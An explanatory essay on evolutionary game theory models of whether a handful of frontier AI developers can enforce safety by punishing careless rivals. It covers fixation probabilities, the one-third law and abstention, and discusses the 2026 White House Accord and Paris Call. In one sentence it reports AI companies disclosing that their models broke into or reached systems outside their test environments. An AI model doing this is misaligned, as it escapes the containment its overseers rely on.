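# Punishing unsafe AI developers when there are only a few: finite-population models and strategic foresight

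## The question, and what large-population models say about punishment

A handful of companies in a few countries develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of its day. Each decides how much time, money and computing power to spend on keeping its systems safe. Longer testing, delayed releases and limits on what a system may do reduce a developer's revenue or its lead over competitors, while much of the danger from skipping these measures falls on other people. Can developers hold each other to safety constraints by punishing those that skip them when there are only four or five developers rather than thousands?

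Punishment here means anything a developer does that hurts a careless rival and, to some extent, the developer itself. A company could withhold security findings from the rival, sue it, or lobby for rules that bind it. States have harsher options. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of two competing AI firms, points to earlier proposals to keep the United States and China cooperating by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

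The theory of such punishment comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people or firms copy whoever does well. Its starting puzzle is that many people in laboratory experiments pay to punish free-riders, even though this leaves them worse off than those who cooperate and let others do the punishing. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), call this a second-order social dilemma, because punishment may solve the problem of free-riding but also lets people free-ride on the punishers. The simplest models of the puzzle assume an infinitely large population, and they are a useful baseline because solving them takes a few lines of algebra.

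### The punishment game

The game has n developers and three strategies. A defector skips the safety constraints. A passive complier follows them but does not sanction defectors. A punisher follows them and sanctions defectors, which lowers its own payoff.

Keeping to the constraints costs a developer t, the alignment tax. When a punisher meets a defector, the defector loses f, the fine, and the punisher loses k, the punishment cost. Let x be the share of punishers in the population, y the share of passive compliers and z the share of defectors. If developers meet each other at random, their average payoffs are these:

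| Strategy | Keeps to the constraints | Sanctions defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | no | no | −fx |
| Passive complier | yes | no | −t |
| Punisher | yes | yes | −t − kz |

The table leaves out the benefit of a safer industry because every developer, including defectors, receives it equally, so it cannot make one strategy spread faster than another. The tax is therefore a net figure, equal to what a developer gives up by being cautious minus its own share of the benefit its caution produces. In the game that Hauert and colleagues use, for example, five players may each pay 1 into a pot, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among the five. A contributor gets back 0.6 from its own payment, so its net loss is 0.4.

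### The replicator equation and its threshold

The replicator equation is the rule for an infinite population in which a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. For punishers it reads

rate of change of x = x · (π_P − π̄)

where π_P is the punishers' payoff and π̄ is the average over the whole population, with each strategy's payoff weighted by its share. The same rule holds for the other two strategies. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) obtains equations of this form for cooperators, defectors and punishers by starting from players who imitate each other and letting their number grow without limit. Only expected payoffs survive that step. In a small population a developer may copy a rival that was merely lucky, but over infinitely many comparisons the luck cancels out.

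Suppose there are no passive compliers, so that z = 1 − x. The punishers' advantage over the defectors is then

π_P − π_D = fx − k(1 − x) − t

and the replicator equation becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) · [fx − k(1 − x) − t].

The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so the bracket alone decides which of them grows. Setting it to zero and solving gives the threshold

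x* = (k + t)/(f + k).

Punishers take over the population if their share starts above x* and die out if it starts below. With t = 1, f = 2 and k = 0.3, the threshold is 1.3/2.3, or about 57%. When punishers make up 50% of the population, they earn 0.15 less than defectors, so their share falls. At 60% they earn 0.08 more, so it rises.

The threshold is below 100% only if f is larger than t, whatever the value of k. A fine smaller than the tax cannot make anyone follow the constraints, even in a population of only punishers. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) finds the same condition for punishment in larger groups. Below a critical fine, defection takes over from every starting point, and above it the outcome depends on the starting point.

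According to the formula, heavier fines or cheaper safety work help punishment get started much more than cheaper enforcement does. In the example, making punishment free would lower the threshold only from 57% to 50%, while halving the tax would lower it to about 35% and doubling the fine to about 30%.

These figures are illustrative, and other settings give other thresholds. In the five-player game of Hauert and colleagues, each player faces four others at once, and each punisher fines each defector 1 at a cost of 0.3. In the symbols used here, f = 4, k = 1.2 and t = 0.4, so the infinite-population threshold is near 31%. That is much lower, but a lone punisher is still far below it.

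### Why punishers fail to spread, and why they fail to last

In the example, defectors in a population with almost no punishers earn roughly zero, since hardly anyone fines them. A newly arrived punisher earns −1.3 because it pays the tax and the cost of sanctioning nearly everyone it meets, so developers that copy success would not copy it. Under the replicator equation, punishers therefore cannot grow from a few to 57% of the population unless some outside event brings them to that level.

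An agreement among many developers could be that event, if enough of them began to punish on the same day. Sharing the work of enforcement does not remove the threshold. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studies a game in which a random fraction of the cooperators must punish in each round and share the cost. No cooperator can avoid punishing permanently, so the model assumes away the second-order dilemma. For large enough fines, and a large enough chance of having to punish, the population still ends in full cooperation or full defection depending on where it began, and a wider range of starting points always leads to full defection. This is because punishers pay in total exactly what defectors lose. When half the players cooperate, fines and punishment costs balance, and the cost of contributing leaves defectors better off. Setting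 k equal to f in the formula above gives the same answer, a threshold of one half plus t/(2f).

Even if punishers cross the threshold and drive out the defectors, passive compliers pose a different problem. They earn kz more than punishers, so they do better when defectors are present and equally well when there are none. This is second-order free-riding, in which passive compliers benefit from punishment but leave others to carry it out. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of punishers to passive compliers shrinks at the rate kz, so it can stay constant but never rise.

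The decay is slow, because defectors are rare when punishers are common. But in a population where everyone complies, a lone defector saves t in tax and loses fx in fines, so defection becomes profitable once x, the share of punishers, drops below t/f, which is 50% in the example. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* describes the sequence. Rare defectors appear through mutation (a switch of strategy made without regard to payoff) or from outside. The punishers eliminate them but decline a little each time. Eventually too few punishers are left to deter anyone, and defectors take over. The punishment cost does matter here, because it sets the speed of the decay.

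Punishers can decline even when there are no defectors, because a developer that intends to punish may still have to pay for monitoring and lawyers. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) includes this kind of fixed cost. If the penalty is large enough, a population of punishers can then repel defectors, but not cooperators who avoid the fixed cost.

Hauert and colleagues object to punishing passive compliers as well, because while nobody defects, nobody can tell them from punishers. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) accepts that costly punishment does not truly resolve the dilemma in a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, but finds that strong enough punishment can resolve it where players interact only with fixed neighbours. This offers little to frontier developers, because there are so few of them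 that each has all the others as neighbours.

### The developers in late 2026 and what they have agreed

The American companies building frontier models are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, the French company Mistral AI and several Chinese companies also train their own models. The United States and China are the two states that matter most. The number of players depends on the purpose of the count, but even a generous count gives only about ten. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets the number of racing labs at three, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Fudenberg and Koh use two firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

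These developers have put their names to some mutual restraint. On 29 September 2026 the five American companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, who had that day told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. The signing followed several disclosures by AI companies that their models had broken into, or reached, systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the text asks for:

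- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and praised the industry's "self-policing". Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and in Gan's economic model it does not slow the race. Trump did tell reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), but any punishment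 would then come from an authority above the developers rather than from their peers.

Six weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories on the first day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the list no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are thus the only companies to have signed both the Accord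 and the Paris Call.

The developers that signed in Paris promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control. All signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits the word. This small difference in wording bears on punishment because rivals can only sanction a breach they can detect. The declaration mentions "clear incentives" for safety but names no sanction for a signatory that breaks its commitments.

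In the game, a developer that honours either text and does nothing more is a passive complier. Both texts describe constraints, which carry a tax, but neither attaches a fine. With f at zero, the threshold formula gives (k + t)/k, which is more than 100%, so no share of signatories would be enough. That is too bleak a description of the industry, since companies can still hurt a careless rival informally, through publicity or by shutting it out of joint work on standards. But developers would have to choose to impose any such fine and bear the cost of doing so, and the replicator equation predicts that few will.

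### What an infinite population leaves out

The prediction assumes an infinite population. An industry of four or five developers differs from that in at least three ways: chance can affect the outcome, each developer affects the others' standing, and developers can plan ahead.

One company's change of leadership has no effect on the share of punishers in an infinite population, but among four developers it moves that share by 25 points, enough to take the industry from 50% to 75% and past the threshold in the example, or back again. In so small a population, whether punishers increase on average matters less than their fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. When there are no defectors, punishers and passive compliers earn the same, so their proportions stay constant under the replicator equation, but in a real population chance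 keeps shifting them. Hauert and colleagues also turned to finite populations because a corrected infinite-population model gave no conclusive answer once players could decline to take part in the game.

Fining one defector among thousands barely changes the average developer's payoff, but fining one among four changes it noticeably. Because imitation depends on differences in payoff, a developer in such a small group can gain an advantage by harming a rival, even if doing so lowers its own payoff.

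The replicator equation also describes players who only look back, copying strategies that have done well so far. A punisher sanctions defectors because that is its strategy, without considering how they will respond. The heads of frontier companies know each other by name, and under the Accord their companies are due to meet regularly. A company may impose a sanction at a loss this year because it expects a rival to be more careful next year. It may also hold back in the hope that another company will act first.

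## How one developer's strategy takes over a finite population

If all the developers in a small industry follow the same strategy and one switches, a few rounds of copying can spread the new strategy to everyone or eliminate it. The chance that it spreads to everyone, called its fixation probability, depends on who copies whom. Most of the literature uses one of two copying rules.

### Two rules for copying

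The older rule is the Moran process, a model from population genetics that Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, adapted to games. Each step consists of two random draws:

1. The first draw picks the player whose strategy spreads. A player's chance is proportional to its fitness, which in most later work is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection strength.
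2. The second draw picks the player that adopts this strategy in place of its own. Everyone has the same chance, including the player from the first draw.

Suppose one of four developers has just switched strategy and w is zero, so payoffs do not matter. The new strategy gains a second follower if the first draw picks the developer that switched (probability 1/4) and the second picks one of the others (3/4), which has a probability of 3/16. It loses its only follower with the same probability. Otherwise nothing changes in that round. The draws repeat until all four developers use the same strategy.

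The Moran process is awkward for the punishment game because fitness has to be positive, while a punisher's payoff there is negative. As Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out, negative payoffs put a ceiling on w. The pairwise-comparison rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, introduced in its present form, has no such limit. Two players meet at random, and one of them copies the other with probability

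1 / (1 + e^(−w · (other's payoff − own payoff))).

This is the Fermi function from statistical physics. If the payoffs are equal, the player copies half the time. If w times the payoff difference is 1 in the other's favour, the player copies 73% of the time, rising to 95% when the product is 3. A player also sometimes copies a rival that is doing slightly worse (27% of the time when the product is −1), so the rule allows for luck and misjudgement. These mistakes disappear as w grows.

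When w is small, both rules lead to the same fixation probabilities. The derivation below uses pairwise comparison because it gives an exact formula for any w.

### The fixation probability

Call the developer that switched the newcomer and the others residents, even though no company has entered or left the industry. Let j be the number of developers using the new strategy, and Δ_j its payoff advantage over the old one when j developers use it. The number j rises by one when a resident compares itself with a newcomer and copies it, and falls by one when a newcomer copies a resident. Both kinds of meeting are equally likely, so only the copying probabilities differ, and their ratio is simple:

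chance that j falls / chance that j rises = e^(−wΔ_j).

Now let φ_j be the chance that the new strategy takes over when it has j followers. With no followers it has already failed, so φ_0 = 0, and with n it has already succeeded, so φ_n = 1. Anywhere in between, Traulsen and Hauert write φ_j as the average of its possible values after the next step, weighted by how likely each is. Rearranging this gives

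φ_(j+1) − φ_j = e^(−wΔ_j) · (φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

Each extra follower therefore raises the chance of a takeover by the previous follower's contribution times e^(−wΔ_j). The first follower contributes φ_1, the second φ_1 · e^(−wΔ_1), the third φ_1 · e^(−w(Δ_1 + Δ_2)), and so on. All n contributions must add up to 1, so

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−w · (Δ_1 + … + Δ_j))), where the sum Σ runs over j from 1 to n − 1.

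For four developers this is

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−wΔ_1) + e^(−w(Δ_1 + Δ_2)) + e^(−w(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + Δ_3))).

Δ_1 appears in three of the terms and Δ_3 in only one, so a strategy's chance of taking over depends more on how well it does while only one developer uses it than on how well it does once it is common.

If both strategies always earn the same, every exponential equals 1 and the formula reduces to 1/n. That is 25% for four developers and 1% for a hundred. Researchers use 1/n as a benchmark. Selection favours a newcomer whose chance of taking over is above 1/n and opposes one whose chance is lower.

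With four developers, a strategy can take over even when selection works against it. If a new strategy always earns less than the old one, with w times the difference equal to −0.5 however many developers use it, it still takes over an industry of four about 10% of the time. In an industry of a hundred, its chance is less than one in a billion billion.

A strategy with no advantage or disadvantage takes over equally often in small and large industries. Each newcomer has a 1/n chance of taking over among n developers, which is lower in a large industry, but a hundred developers produce 25 times as many newcomers as four do. If each developer switches at rate u, such a strategy takes over at rate n × u × 1/n, which is u for any number of developers. A worse strategy, however, takes over more often in a small industry.

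### Stability when there are n players

Whether an established strategy can hold its ground depends on four payoffs:

| | Against the new strategy | Against the old strategy |
|---|---|---|
| New strategy earns | a | b |
| Old strategy earns | c | d |

In an infinite population the old strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer earns less than the residents, that is, if b is less than d. (There is a further condition for ties.) Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, replace this with two conditions for a population of n:

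- Selection opposes invasion: a single newcomer earns less than the residents. It meets n − 1 residents, while each resident meets the newcomer and n − 2 other residents, so the condition is b(n − 1) < c + d(n − 2).
- Selection opposes replacement: the newcomer's fixation probability is below 1/n. When selection is weak, this means a(n − 2) + b(2n − 1) < c(n + 1) + d(2n − 4).

Both conditions are necessary because selection can oppose a strategy while it is rare, but the strategy may still have a chance above 1/n of taking over if it does well once it is common. With only two players, both conditions reduce to b < c, so they depend only on which player does better in their one encounter. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer based a different definition of stability on this kind of relative payoff. Nowak and colleagues conclude that in small populations the traditional definition is neither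 necessary nor sufficient for stability in their sense.

The main example from Nowak and colleagues is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. The residents always defect, and the newcomer plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating its partner's previous move. In an infinite population, tit-for-tat spreads only if it starts at more than 14% of the population when each pair plays five rounds, or more than 6% when each pair plays ten, so a lone player cannot spread. But they found a range of finite population sizes in which selection favours a single tit-for-tat player.

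Selection favors tit-for-tat taking over only in populations of intermediate size. Selection against a rare tit-for-tat player is too strong in a very large population, while cooperating helps a direct competitor too much in a very small one. Under weak selection, tit-for-tat needs more than 3 rounds per pair in a large population, more than 6.75 with four players, and more than 10.5 with three.

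The fixation formula shows what goes wrong with four players and five rounds. A lone tit-for-tat player earns 7/3 less per opponent than the defectors do. Two tit-for-tat players earn exactly as much as the two defectors, and three earn 7/3 more than the last one. The late gain equals the early loss, but the early loss counts in more terms, and the formula becomes

φ_1 = 1 / (2 + 2e^(7w/3)).

This chance is 22% when w is 0.1 and 4% when w is 1, both below the benchmark of 25%. With a hundred players and w at 0.1, tit-for-tat has a 1.6% chance, which is above the benchmark of 1%. So selection favours tit-for-tat in the larger population, although a lone tit-for-tat player still fails to take over about 98 times in 100.

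### The one-third law

Tit-for-tat and constant defection are each the best reply to themselves. For games like this, Nowak and colleagues found that weak selection in a large population favours the newcomer if the infinite-population threshold x* is below one third and opposes it if x* is above one third.

The reason lies in the fixation formula. When w is small, each exponential is roughly 1 minus its exponent's size, and the denominator becomes

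n − w · [(n − 1)Δ_1 + (n − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_(n−1)].

Selection favours the new strategy if the sum in square brackets is positive. The weights in the sum are largest when the new strategy has few followers and shrink steadily as it spreads. In a large population, the weighted average share of followers is one third. Since the payoff advantage is linear in the share of followers, the sum is positive exactly when the new strategy earns more than the old one when one third of the population follows it.

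Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain the same weights by counting encounters. Most takeover attempts fail early, so most changes in the number of newcomers happen while newcomers are scarce. Over an average attempt in a large population, both types of player meet residents twice as often as they meet newcomers.

It would be convenient to apply this law to punishers, whose threshold was 57% in the first example above and 31% in the game of Hauert and colleagues. With four developers, that would be a mistake. According to the exact counts by Ohtsuki and colleagues, a newcomer among four players meets its own kind in only two of nine encounters, because it cannot meet itself. A resident meets newcomers in five of nine. The condition for selection to favour the newcomer is therefore

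- 2a + 7b > 5c + 4d with four players
- a + 2b > c + 2d in a large population.

Five-round tit-for-tat satisfies the law, since its threshold of 14% is far below one third. With four players, however, the two sides of the condition are 58 and 65, so the condition fails. It first holds with six players.

The law depends just as much on weak selection, because it requires n times w to be far below 1. As that product grows, the threshold has to be further below one third for selection to favour the newcomer. In the extreme case, the result is the same as the replicator equation's, and a strategy that loses when rare never takes over. Selection among AI developers could well be strong, since a company that sees a rival pull ahead has good reason to respond.

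### How the answer changes with population size

Taylor and colleagues studied games with fixed payoffs, changing only the number of players. In one game the threshold is 2/9, below one third. Selection opposes the newcomer in populations of up to 9, favours it from 10 to 76, and opposes it again from 77 upwards, where selection is no longer weak relative to population size.

Another of their examples is more relevant to a small industry. The new strategy earns more than the old one whatever share of the population uses it, so it always wins in an infinite population. But when players using different strategies meet, the new strategy earns 1.02 and the old one earns 3. In populations of 21 or fewer, this gap makes selection favour the old strategy.

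Whether the one-third law holds also depends on which simplification comes first. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, prove that it holds if selection becomes weak before the population becomes large. If the population becomes large first, selection never favours a newcomer that does worse when rare, however low its threshold. In either order, the new strategy is better at replacing the old one than the old one is at replacing it if a + b is greater than c + d. This condition is more useful for a small industry than the one-third law, because pairwise comparison gives an exact version of it for any n and any w.

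Most of these results concern whether a newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/n, a benchmark that falls as n rises. In *More can be better*, Pires and Broom (2022) instead studied how the chance itself changes with population size in the Moran process, for all 24 rankings of four different payoffs. They proved that for nine rankings the chance always falls as the population grows. For twelve others they found cases in which it rises over some range of sizes, and they suspect that this had been missed because researchers usually assumed weak selection. The punishment game's payoffs, tabulated earlier, meet the conditions of the proof once a constant is added to make them positive, so a lone punisher's chance falls with each additional developer.

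### From single takeovers to shares of time

A fixation probability describes only one newcomer's attempt to take over the population. To find out which strategy an industry follows most of the time, researchers usually assume that mutation is rare. Each newcomer's strategy then takes over or dies out before the next mutation occurs, so the population is almost always uniform. It stays in one uniform state, such as all defectors, until a newcomer's strategy takes over.

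Each strategy corresponds to one uniform state. For every pair of states, the rate of jumps from one to the other is the chance that a mutation produces the new strategy multiplied by the probability that it then takes over. These rates determine the share of time the population spends in each state, given that it enters each state as often as it leaves it.

With two strategies the result fits on one line. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, proves it for populations in which mutations in both directions are equally likely:

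share of time for A = φ(A) / (φ(A) + φ(B)),

where φ(A) is the chance that a single A takes over a population of B, and φ(B) the reverse. If A succeeds 30% of the time and B 10%, the population spends three quarters of its time at A. Under pairwise comparison the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the sum of all the payoff differences, so the share becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−w · (Δ_1 + … + Δ_(n−1)))).

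For five-round tit-for-tat against constant defection, with w at 0.1, this gives the following shares:

| Players | Share of time at tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | nearly 100% |

The payoffs per encounter are the same in every row. With four players, the differences cancel out and the share is 50% for any selection strength w, so even strong selection would not help cooperation.

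Adding more strategies can produce cycles. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) modeled players who always defect, always cooperate or play tit-for-tat. Their populations moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection, much as punishers give way to passive compliers and then to defectors. The population can spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat, even though constant defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that does better against itself than any other strategy does against it.

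Chassang applies the method to AI agents that trade with one another. Some agents share with humans and trade only with partners that both share and enforce the same rule on others. These agents are stable in an infinite population, but in a finite population with rare mutation, their long-run proportion shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

These shares are averages over many takeovers. If mutation is rare, four developers might go decades without a takeover, and the strategies they started with would then matter more than the long-run shares.

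### When mutation is frequent

If mutation is common, a second newcomer appears before the first has succeeded or failed. Three strategies can then be present at once, and a formula for contests between two no longer applies. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) tests the approximation by comparing its long-run distribution with the true one. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) shows that the population stays close to uniform when the mutation rate times the population size is far below 1. If 1% of steps are mutations, that product is 0.04 for four developers and 1 for a hundred, so the approximation suits small industries better than large ones. It works poorly for games of coexistence, where each strategy does best when rare, because the time until one of them wins grows exponentially with both n and w.

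Frontier developers may still not meet the condition that mutation is rare relative to copying. If companies copy each other's safety practices about once a year, and new leaders or experiments change those practices almost as often, then mutation is frequent.

A model of four developers does not need the approximation. Three strategies can be divided among four developers in only 15 ways, compared with 5,151 for a hundred developers, so a computer can solve the whole system at any mutation rate. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) uses this method for a game with three strategies. When there are only two strategies, their ranking is the same at any mutation rate. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen show in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* that A is the more common strategy if a(n − 2) + bn is greater than cn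 + d(n − 2).

The results depend on which strategies players mutate to, as well as how often they mutate. Most models assume that a mutating player is equally likely to adopt any other strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried other reasonable patterns and found less cooperation in both a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game with costly punishment. For developers, equal chances seem unlikely, since quietly dropping enforcement takes less effort than setting it up. Chassang makes a similar point about AI agents, whose written principles can weaken in many more ways than they can recover.

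The method also depends on imitation. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) requires that only mutation can end a uniform state. Imitation guarantees this, because nobody can copy a strategy that no one is using. A developer that works out its own best response can adopt an unused strategy without a mutation, whenever that would improve its payoff.

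## Punishment in finite populations: what the models found

A lone punisher cannot spread in an infinite population, because punishing nearly everyone it meets lowers its own payoff. In a finite population it sometimes can, and Hauert and colleagues found that punishers may even predominate most of the time, provided players are free to stay out of the game. If everyone has to take part, defectors predominate instead. Whether punishment could become established among frontier AI developers therefore depends a good deal on whether they can leave the race.

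### A game that players can leave

In each round, five players picked at random from a population of 100 can join a shared project, the pot game described earlier. Besides defectors, passive compliers and punishers, the population includes abstainers, who stay out and earn a fixed income of 1. Passive compliers and punishers each pay 1 into the pot, which is tripled and shared equally among everyone who joined. Each punisher fines each defector 1, at a cost to itself of 0.3.

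If S players join and C of them pay in, the payoffs are:

| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defector | 3C/S − number of punishers in the group |
| Passive complier | 3C/S − 1 |
| Punisher | 3C/S − 1 − 0.3 × number of defectors in the group |
| Abstainer | 1 |

A player who is the only one to join also earns 1, because the project does not go ahead. If all five contribute, each earns 2, and if all five defect, each earns nothing. Staying out is therefore better than joining a project where everyone defects, but worse than joining one where everyone contributes.

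James Fowler proposed in 2005 that the freedom to abstain could lead to punishment. His model assumed that a single contributor could run the project alone and that punishers could identify passive compliers even when nobody was defecting. *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier draft of the same work, drops both assumptions and considers an infinite population. Depending on where it starts, the population either settles on a mixture of punishers and passive compliers or cycles endlessly among the other three strategies, and punishers still cannot spread when they are rare.

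With 100 players and rare mutation they can. Hauert and colleagues used the Moran process with a selection strength of 0.249 and calculated the share of time the population spends at each strategy:

| | Free to leave | Nobody can leave | Free to leave, no punishers | Free to leave, but punishers also fine abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers | 72% | 0% | – | 40% |
| Passive compliers | 14% | 0% | 39% | 24% |
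| Abstainers | 9% | – | 48% | 28% |
| Defectors | 5% | 100% | 13% | 8% |

### The cycle behind the numbers

When everyone defects, they all earn nothing. A single abstainer earns 1, so abstaining spreads to the whole population 25% of the time, compared with the 1% expected under neutral drift.

In a population of abstainers, a lone contributor has nobody to work with and earns a payoff of 1, the same as everyone else. But if a second contributor appears, the two sometimes end up in the same group and earn 2 each. A single contributor takes over the population 7% of the time, whether it is a passive complier or a punisher, since there are no defectors to fine.

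What happens next depends on whether the population is made up of passive compliers or punishers. A defector takes over a population of passive compliers 8% of the time, and the cycle starts again. Among punishers, a lone defector saves 0.4 by not paying in but loses 4 in fines, so only passive compliers can replace punishers. The two earn the same when there are no defectors, so a single passive complier has the neutral 1% chance of taking over.

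Punishers thus take over from abstainers no more easily than passive compliers do. They reach 72% because they take so long to be replaced. In longer simulations, punishers occasionally lost their dominance when passive compliers became common by chance and defectors then spread. Punishers became dominant again after a few more turns of the cycle.

Abstaining also helps punishers when several strategies are present at once, because it makes groups smaller. A player who pays in 1 gets back only 0.6 of it in a group of five, but 1.5 in a group of two, so in a group of two paying in is worthwhile whatever the other player does. The draft's general rule is that the dilemma disappears when the group is smaller than the pot's multiplier, which is 3 here. Small groups also contain fewer defectors, and a punisher pays 0.3 to punish one defector but 1.2 to punish four.

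Punishers hold on less well in a smaller population, because random drift towards passive compliers is faster there. The effect is easiest to see when selection is so strong that players never copy anyone who earns less. Abstainers then always replace defectors, and defectors always replace passive compliers. A lone contributor among abstainers succeeds half the time, and punishers and passive compliers replace each other with probability 1/n. Balancing these rates gives punishers a share of

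(n + 2)/(n + 8)

and each of the other strategies a share of 2/(n + 8). With 100 players, punishers have 94% of the time. With four players, who all belong to the same group, they have 50%.

### When nobody can leave

Without abstainers, a population of defectors can change only if a punisher or a passive complier takes over directly. For the 100 players in this game, the fixation formula gives each a chance of between one and two in a million. If one player tried punishing every week, it would take roughly 20,000 years for punishers to take over for the first time. Punishment would eventually become established by chance, but it would be absent almost all of the time.

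This result is for 100 players. If four players instead form a single group and everything else stays the same, a lone punisher takes over from defectors 22% of the time, not far below the 25% expected under neutral drift.

Defectors also owe part of their success to strong selection. When selection is weak, according to the draft by Hauert and colleagues, punishers are the most common strategy even if nobody can leave, provided that

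3(g − r) < g(g − 1) × (fine − punishment cost),

where g is the size of the group and r the number that multiplies the pot. In the game above, the left side is 6 and the right side 14, so the condition holds. It can never hold if defectors hit back so hard that punishing costs as much as the fine takes. That matters for companies, which can answer a lawsuit with a countersuit.

### Punishing more than defectors

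Passive compliers are the reason punishers lose power, but Hauert and colleagues found that punishing them as well made very little difference across various sizes of fines and costs. When mutation is rare, the population hardly ever contains punishers, passive compliers and defectors at the same time, so punishers seldom see anyone fail to fine a defector.

Punishing abstainers reduced cooperation. When punishers fined abstainers as heavily as defectors, the share of time they prevailed fell from 72% to 40%. The fines protect punishers once they are established, but a lone punisher among abstainers loses payoff by fining everyone else in its group, so its chance of taking over drops from 7% to 0.5%.

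García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, extend this by asking who can punish whom. In the original game, only compliers can punish, and they can punish only defectors. If players can comply, defect or abstain, and can punish or spare each of those three types, there are 3 × 8 = 24 strategies. Some look perverse, such as defecting and fining compliers. Cooperation collapses when all 24 strategies are available.

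Cooperation does not collapse if abstainers can neither punish nor be punished. Nine strategies remain, and under strong selection cooperation is as common as in the original game, even though defectors can still punish compliers. Protecting abstainers probably matters because defectors who fine them stop abstention from replacing defection. In their 2012 work on mutation, García and Traulsen found that defecting and fining abstainers was one of the three most common strategies in the full set.

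They object more broadly to modellers choosing strategies by hand. Two of the four strategies in the original game contribute to the pot and only one defects, which biases the game towards cooperation before selection begins. They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity, even those that seem pointless, because a rare strategy may open or close a path between two common ones. They also want modellers to specify the situation the game represents. For instance, whether abstainers can be fined depends on what they have abstained from.

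### Other mutation rates and patterns

The shares of time above assume that mutations are rare. Simulations by Hauert and colleagues matched them for mutation rates up to about one in 100, the inverse of the population size.

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, looked at much higher rates. Mutation then keeps producing defectors, so punishers have to go on fining them and never stop paying. Passive compliers, who bear none of this cost, do best. This happens whether or not players can leave. Punishers are barely more common than defectors on average, yet they are the reason that compliance wins. (The 2007 paper had reported that punishers themselves could prevail at high mutation rates when nobody can leave.)

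This result does not carry over well to four developers, though it would otherwise be encouraging for an industry whose members often change course. It requires the population size times the mutation rate to be far above 1, so that every strategy is always present. Four developers can hold all four strategies only if each follows a different one, and if any of them switches, its old strategy disappears.

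The results also depend on how often each type of player tries a new strategy. García and Traulsen made abstainers less likely than other players to do so, on the grounds that joining a risky project takes more courage than leaving it. If abstainers are reluctant enough, the population spends most of its time abstaining. Under strong selection, this happens when they try other strategies at less than 2/(n + 6) of the normal rate, which is about one fiftieth with 100 players and one fifth with four. A frontier developer that had sold its computing power and lost its researchers could easily be that slow to return.

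### Punishment paid for in advance

In the models described so far, punishers pay for each fine as they impose it, which is called peer punishment. With pool punishment, players pay into a fund before the project begins, without knowing whether anyone will defect, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Anyone can check who has paid, so second-order free-riders are easy to find, but the fund costs money even when no one defects.

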